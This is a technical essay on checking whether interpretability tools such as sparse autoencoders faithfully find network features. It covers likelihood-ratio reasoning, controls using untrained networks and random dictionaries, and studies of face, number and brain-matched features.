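LR = P(match if the tool is faithful) / P(match if it is not)

The updated odds of a claim are its prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1.

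In the first case, edges, a faithful tool would almost certainly report edge features in a network that has them, so we assume a 0.95 probability of a match. An unfaithful tool would probably report them too, because so many methods produce edges from photographs. If that probability is 0.80, the likelihood ratio is about 1.19, and a match raises the team's belief that the tool is faithful from 50% to only 54%.

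Now suppose the expected answer is a detailed set of tuning curves for responses to curved lines, with peaks at particular angles, a particular width and little change when the colour changes. A faithful tool might fail this test by dividing the range of angles differently, so suppose it passes with probability 0.70. An unfaithful tool would rarely produce the whole pattern, say with probability 0.10. The ratio is 7, so a match raises the probability that the tool is faithful from 50% to about 88%. These figures are illustrative, but a test that faithful tools often fail can still be the better test if unfaithful tools rarely pass it.

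Failing the edge test is slightly stronger evidence against a tool than failing the curve test. If the tool finds no edges, the ratio is 0.05/0.20 and the belief drops to 20%. If it fails the curve test, the ratio is 0.30/0.90 and the belief drops to 25%. The edge test is therefore useful for rejecting bad tools, though it can hardly confirm a good one.

A team would need twelve independent matches as weak as the one for edges to outweigh a single match on the curve test. Matches for edges at twelve different angles would not be independent, since whatever produces edges at one angle is likely to produce them at the others.

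The transfer assumption affects the numerator of the ratio. Suppose a faithful tool reports a feature with probability 0.90 if the network has it and 0.05 if it doesn't, while an unfaithful tool produces a match 10% of the time in either case. If the team thinks the network has a 50% chance of having the feature, a faithful tool will produce a match with probability 0.475. A match then raises the team's confidence that the tool is faithful from 50% to 83%, and a miss lowers it to 37%. If the team first confirms separately that the network has the feature, a match raises that confidence to 90% and a miss lowers it to 10%, so the confirmation mainly makes a miss more informative.

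### Estimating the denominator

The bottom of the ratio is harder to judge, partly because long dictionaries offer so many chances of a match. Suppose each unrelated feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the expected description. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, the probability that at least one fits is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^24,576 ≈ 0.91

If the description is detailed enough that each unrelated feature has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting, the probability falls to about 2.4%. Nobody can calculate these chances for a real dictionary, because its features are neither random nor independent. But a team can estimate the overall rate by running the same test where a match cannot mean what the team wants to claim.

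One such control applies the tool to an untrained copy of the network. The copy has learned nothing, so any match comes from the images, the network's design or the tool. A second control applies a crippled tool to the trained network, which shows how much of the match depends on what the tool learned. The crippled SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built could be used for this. If an SAE with fixed random directions passes a tuning-curve test as often as an ordinary one, passing is not evidence that the ordinary one learned the right directions.

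The two controls address different mistakes. A tool could pass the first by finding something that exists only in trained networks, but still divide it into the wrong features. It could also fail the first after correctly identifying a feature, because random networks preserve some of the structure in their inputs. In that case, the mistake would be to attribute the feature to training.

### Faces and numbers in untrained networks

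Some properties that seem to require learning also appear in random networks. Monkeys have neurons in the inferotemporal cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for similar units in AlexNet with random weights. They showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, controlling their brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces at a significance level of 0.001.

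Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer qualified. The researchers did not correct for the number of units they tested, but the missing correction does not explain the result. If no unit distinguished faces from the other pictures, about 43 would pass a two-sided test by chance, and only half of those would prefer faces.

The units also responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, and they preferred faces in several new sets of pictures. Images synthesised to activate them had a face-like layout. A classifier that used 465 of these units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer. The units' average score on an index of face selectivity was not significantly different from that of monkey neurons, although the two distributions differed on a second test. Some units were selective for other categories, covering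 39 of the 1,000 in ImageNet.

The figure of 250 depends on what counts as a unit. A convolutional layer repeats each filter across the image, and Baek and colleagues counted the 169 copies of each filter as separate units because the copies differed in selectivity. When Pospisil and colleagues studied a trained AlexNet, they examined only each filter's central copy. If the centre is typical, counting this way would reduce the 250 to one or two face-selective units among the layer's 256 filters.

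The face-selective units became more selective when Baek and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet with added faces, and less selective when they trained it on 500 categories without recognisable faces. But even the network trained with added faces had fewer of these units than an untrained one. A team that counted them to measure what a network had learned about faces would wrongly conclude that the untrained network had learned more.

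The same laboratory, at the South Korean university KAIST, reported a similar result for number. Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, and less strongly the further the number is from it. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes units tuned this way in random networks. Their responses followed the Weber–Fechner law, which extends Weber's result on just noticeable differences, and could be used to compare numbers of dots even when a comparison based on total dot area would have given the wrong answer. The units seem to arise when the network combines earlier units whose activity rises with number and others whose activity falls.

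### Disputes over what counts as selective

Researchers had already used untrained networks to criticize findings about number. An earlier study had reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an object-recognition network were selective for number. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to an untrained copy and found 12.8%. The original study had used seven images for each combination of number and dot style, 336 in all. When Zhang and Wu retested the trained network with 20 images per combination, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the original result came from using too few images.

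Their control with the untrained network is convincing, but the falling percentages are harder to interpret. To qualify, a unit had to show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the style of the dots, such as their size or shape. More images make small effects easier to detect, so a unit that responds mainly to number but slightly to dot size will qualify in a small experiment and fail in a large one. The decline therefore shows that hardly any units ignored the style of the dots completely, but not that their response to number was an accident. Units can meet the strict requirement, however, since about 60% of those in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to recognise numbers of dots still qualified with 100 images per combination.

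*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) reports a similar comparison using displays of zero to four dots. Nasr had also worked on the study that Zhang and Wu criticised. Again, more units qualified in the untrained network (16.9%) than in the trained one (10.5%), and the average tuning curves looked similar. But responses varied far more in the untrained network, with an average standard error of 0.35 on normalised responses, compared with 0.043 after training. A test of the average curves alone would miss this difference.

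Deleting units can also show that a network doesn't need the units that have the expected tuning. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* examines units that were sensitive to number before a network was trained on number and that kept the same preference afterwards. Removing these units left the trained network's accuracy at 99.7%, while keeping only these units reduced it to 25%.

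*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) most directly challenges the claims about faces in untrained networks. The study used pictures that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene areas in the human brain. To count as a face unit, a unit had to respond more strongly to faces than to every other category, at a far stricter threshold than Baek and colleagues had used, and keep that preference on a second set of pictures. Trained networks of many designs had units that passed, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. Some units in untrained networks met a looser threshold, but their preferences did not consistently hold for the second set of pictures.

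The two studies of faces conflict less than they appear to. Random networks may well contain many weakly selective units that pass Baek and colleagues' threshold but not the stricter one. In a known-answer test, the choice of threshold greatly changes how likely a match is without learning. Under the looser definition, a team would find face-selective units in almost every random network, so finding them in a trained one is no evidence of learning.

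Under the stricter definition, none of the 20 untrained control networks passed, which makes a match much more informative. But 20 controls cannot show that the pass rate is zero. Even if the rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 20 independent networks passed (0.86²⁰). At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be 0.70 / 0.14 = 5. This calculation is approximate because the 20 networks had only four designs, so their results may not be independent.

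### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The experiments on faces and number examined single units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of those models. One version replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words or pieces of words, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

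They also needed a version in which the SAE should find nothing interpretable. For this, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, so the model could not detect repeated words.

A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction measures were often similar too.

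Entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used it to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature active only on "small" has zero entropy, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has three bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It stayed low in the random models because many features detected only one word.

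The written descriptions could make features seem more general than the examples justified. One feature in a partly random model was active on "small" in all three examples shown, but its description referred to adjectives of size in general. A detector for the word "small" would explain those examples equally well. An interpretability researcher who read only the description might think the network had learned a concept of size.

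Some features of the trained model had activity spread over many words and were still easy to predict from their descriptions, which was not typical of the random versions. Heap and colleagues claim that a good average score cannot establish that such features exist, not that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which the same kind of score distinguished trained from random single-layer language models. Heap and colleagues' own results partly agree, since random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low. They also cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure about chess from a trained transformer than from a random one. They suggest that language may be a special case because words are already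 sparse and meaningful before the network processes them. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare.

Photographs probably fall between the two. A single pixel means much less than a word, but the sparse structure of edges survives a random layer, so an SAE on an untrained image network might pass a test for edges and fail one for detailed curve tuning. This is only a prediction, and the face-selective units found in random networks are a good reason to run the control rather than rely on intuition.

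### Recall and precision

A list of reference findings can help measure recall, the share of real features that a tool finds, but not precision, the share of the tool's reported features that are real.

Suppose separate tests confirm that a network has features for 50 known findings, and the tool reports 40 of them. Its recall on the list is 80%. If its dictionary has 24,576 features and each of the 40 findings matches a different one, 24,536 features match nothing on the list. The tool's precision is 100% if all of these are real and 0.16% if all are artefacts. The list cannot narrow this range, because a real feature may be missing from it, as high-low frequency detectors would have been before the mouse study.

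Even the 80% applies only to the features on the list. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on planted features found little besides the most frequent ones. Those SAEs might have had close to 100% recall on a list of 50 very frequent features. Vision scientists may well have discovered common properties such as edges before rare ones, so a list based on their findings could make a tool look more complete than it is.

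Padding a tool's dictionary also tends to raise its recall, since a longer list has more chances to match. A team can correct for this by running the test with a random dictionary of the same size. If the tool matches 40 of the 50 findings and the random dictionary matches 15, the tool's corrected recall is (40 − 15) / (50 − 15), or 71%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way.

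To estimate precision in a real network, a team would have to experimentally test a random sample of the features the tool reports, whether or not they resemble anything in human vision. This is unnecessary with planted features because the designer knows the complete list.

### Several controls for one claim

A control is useful only if it could expose the specific mistake that might undermine a claim. *Sparse Groundings*, a 2026 benchmark, applies this principle in its tests of what image networks represent. Researchers often support a claim about an object by training a probe on the patches that cover it. The probe may succeed because those patches represent the object, but it could also use their positions, the background or information that the network has spread across the whole image.

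The benchmark therefore compares three readings, each taken from the same number of patches. The first comes from the patches that cover the object. The second comes from the same positions in a blank image, which keeps the patches' coordinates but removes the picture's content. The third comes from background patches, which keep the context but leave out the object.

The clearest result comes from a probe for object position in SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. The probe predicted which cell of a 7 × 7 grid contained the object, and guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.991 from the object's patches and 0.998 from a blank image, so the first score does not show that the network represents where the object is.

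The blank image contained no object to locate. Vision transformers give each patch information about its own position, so the experimenter supplied the answer by choosing which patches to read. Accuracy on the blank image was at least 0.978 for all eight representations in the benchmark (six image encoders and two sets of SAE features). If a team counts any accuracy above 0.95 as a match, the blank image passes too, and the likelihood ratio for the claim about objects is close to 1.

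The background reading raised a different problem because the information is real but not confined to the object's location. In all six encoders, a probe could identify the object and its attributes from patches that did not cover it as well as from those that did. The "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 are an example of how a network could store this information.

The benchmark records each result on a "claim card", which states the property, the controls, the method and the verdict. It combines the cards into a profile of evidence instead of a single score. A profile suits perceptual findings well because a network can pass one control and fail another. The profiles agreed with performance on separate tests of segmentation and depth, but they did not predict how well encoders distinguished fine-grained categories, and the link with counting was fragile.

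The researchers applied the controls to objects in natural photographs as well as to simple artificial pictures on a grey background. In the photographs, five of the six encoders did better with the object's patches than with the strongest control. The exception in both kinds of picture was MAE, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

The same approach would help with depth cues. DINOv2 has a feature that responds to patches at the bottom of the picture, and a team could easily mistake it for one that represents an object's height in the visual field. If the feature responds just as strongly to a blank image, it represents the position of the patch and nothing about an object.

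*Sparse Groundings* takes its correct answers from how its pictures were made, rather than from findings about people. The designers know the object's colour or position because they made the picture, much as a renderer supplies the true lighting.

### Matching features to brain recordings

Some researchers compare a tool's features directly with brain activity instead of with the list of findings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on each layer of six image networks. They compared its units with functional MRI recordings from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in the scanner. Functional MRI measures blood oxygenation in small volumes of the brain called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers looked for the SAE unit whose activity across the same photographs was most similar to the voxel's.

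The similarity measure was the cosine, which equals the ordinary correlation here because both sets of responses were standardised. The highest value for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over voxels, taking the best unit from all six networks for each, was 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variance, though noise in the recordings limits how high the correlation could go.

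Choosing the best of so many units inflates the correlation, but not by enough to explain the result. A vision transformer of the kind they used has about 150,000 SAE units over its twelve layers. If the units were unrelated to a voxel, the best one would typically correlate with it at about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs. The units that best matched voxels in areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food also tended to respond to pictures of those things.

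These matches have a clear advantage over names that researchers give to features, because nobody adjusted the brain recordings to fit the SAE, and the brain areas for faces and scenes were known long before the SAE existed. The recordings can also suggest matches for features that psychologists have never described.

But even an SAE that is not faithful to the network could have units that match the brain. Many directions in a network's activation space will be related to the contents of the photographs, and some will correlate with the brain whether or not the network treats them as separate features. To credit the SAE with the match, a team would have to compare its units with the same number of random directions from the same layer. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the correlation depends on training. In addition, Mao and colleagues compared the units' values before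 the step that sets negative values to zero, so their similarity scores do not test the sparse activity that an SAE is supposed to recover.

Dipani and Ratan Murty's results also show that network units can share a brain region's preference for a category and still differ from it in their responses to individual photographs. They measured the average responses of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other categories, to 515 photographs. After correction for noise, the median correlation between people was 0.98. The face-selective units of their best network fell 0.32 short of the agreement among people. The gaps for bodies and scenes were 0.25 and 0.31.

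Those units were not especially important for predicting brain responses either. When Dipani and Ratan Murty removed them, the rest of the layer predicted the responses of the human areas about as well as the whole layer had. The selective units alone did worse. So a network can contain the information needed to predict a face area's responses without concentrating it in the units that a researcher would label "face".

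Even a high correlation over photographs doesn't show which feature a unit represents, because properties occur together in ordinary scenes. An SAE unit that responds to skin colour and one that responds to the arrangement of eyes and mouth could both correlate with a voxel in a face area. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by showing green-skinned faces and skin-coloured objects without faces to both the network and people in a scanner. If the voxel responds to the arrangement and the SAE unit to the colour, then they correlated because the two properties occurred together in the photographs, not because they represent the same feature.
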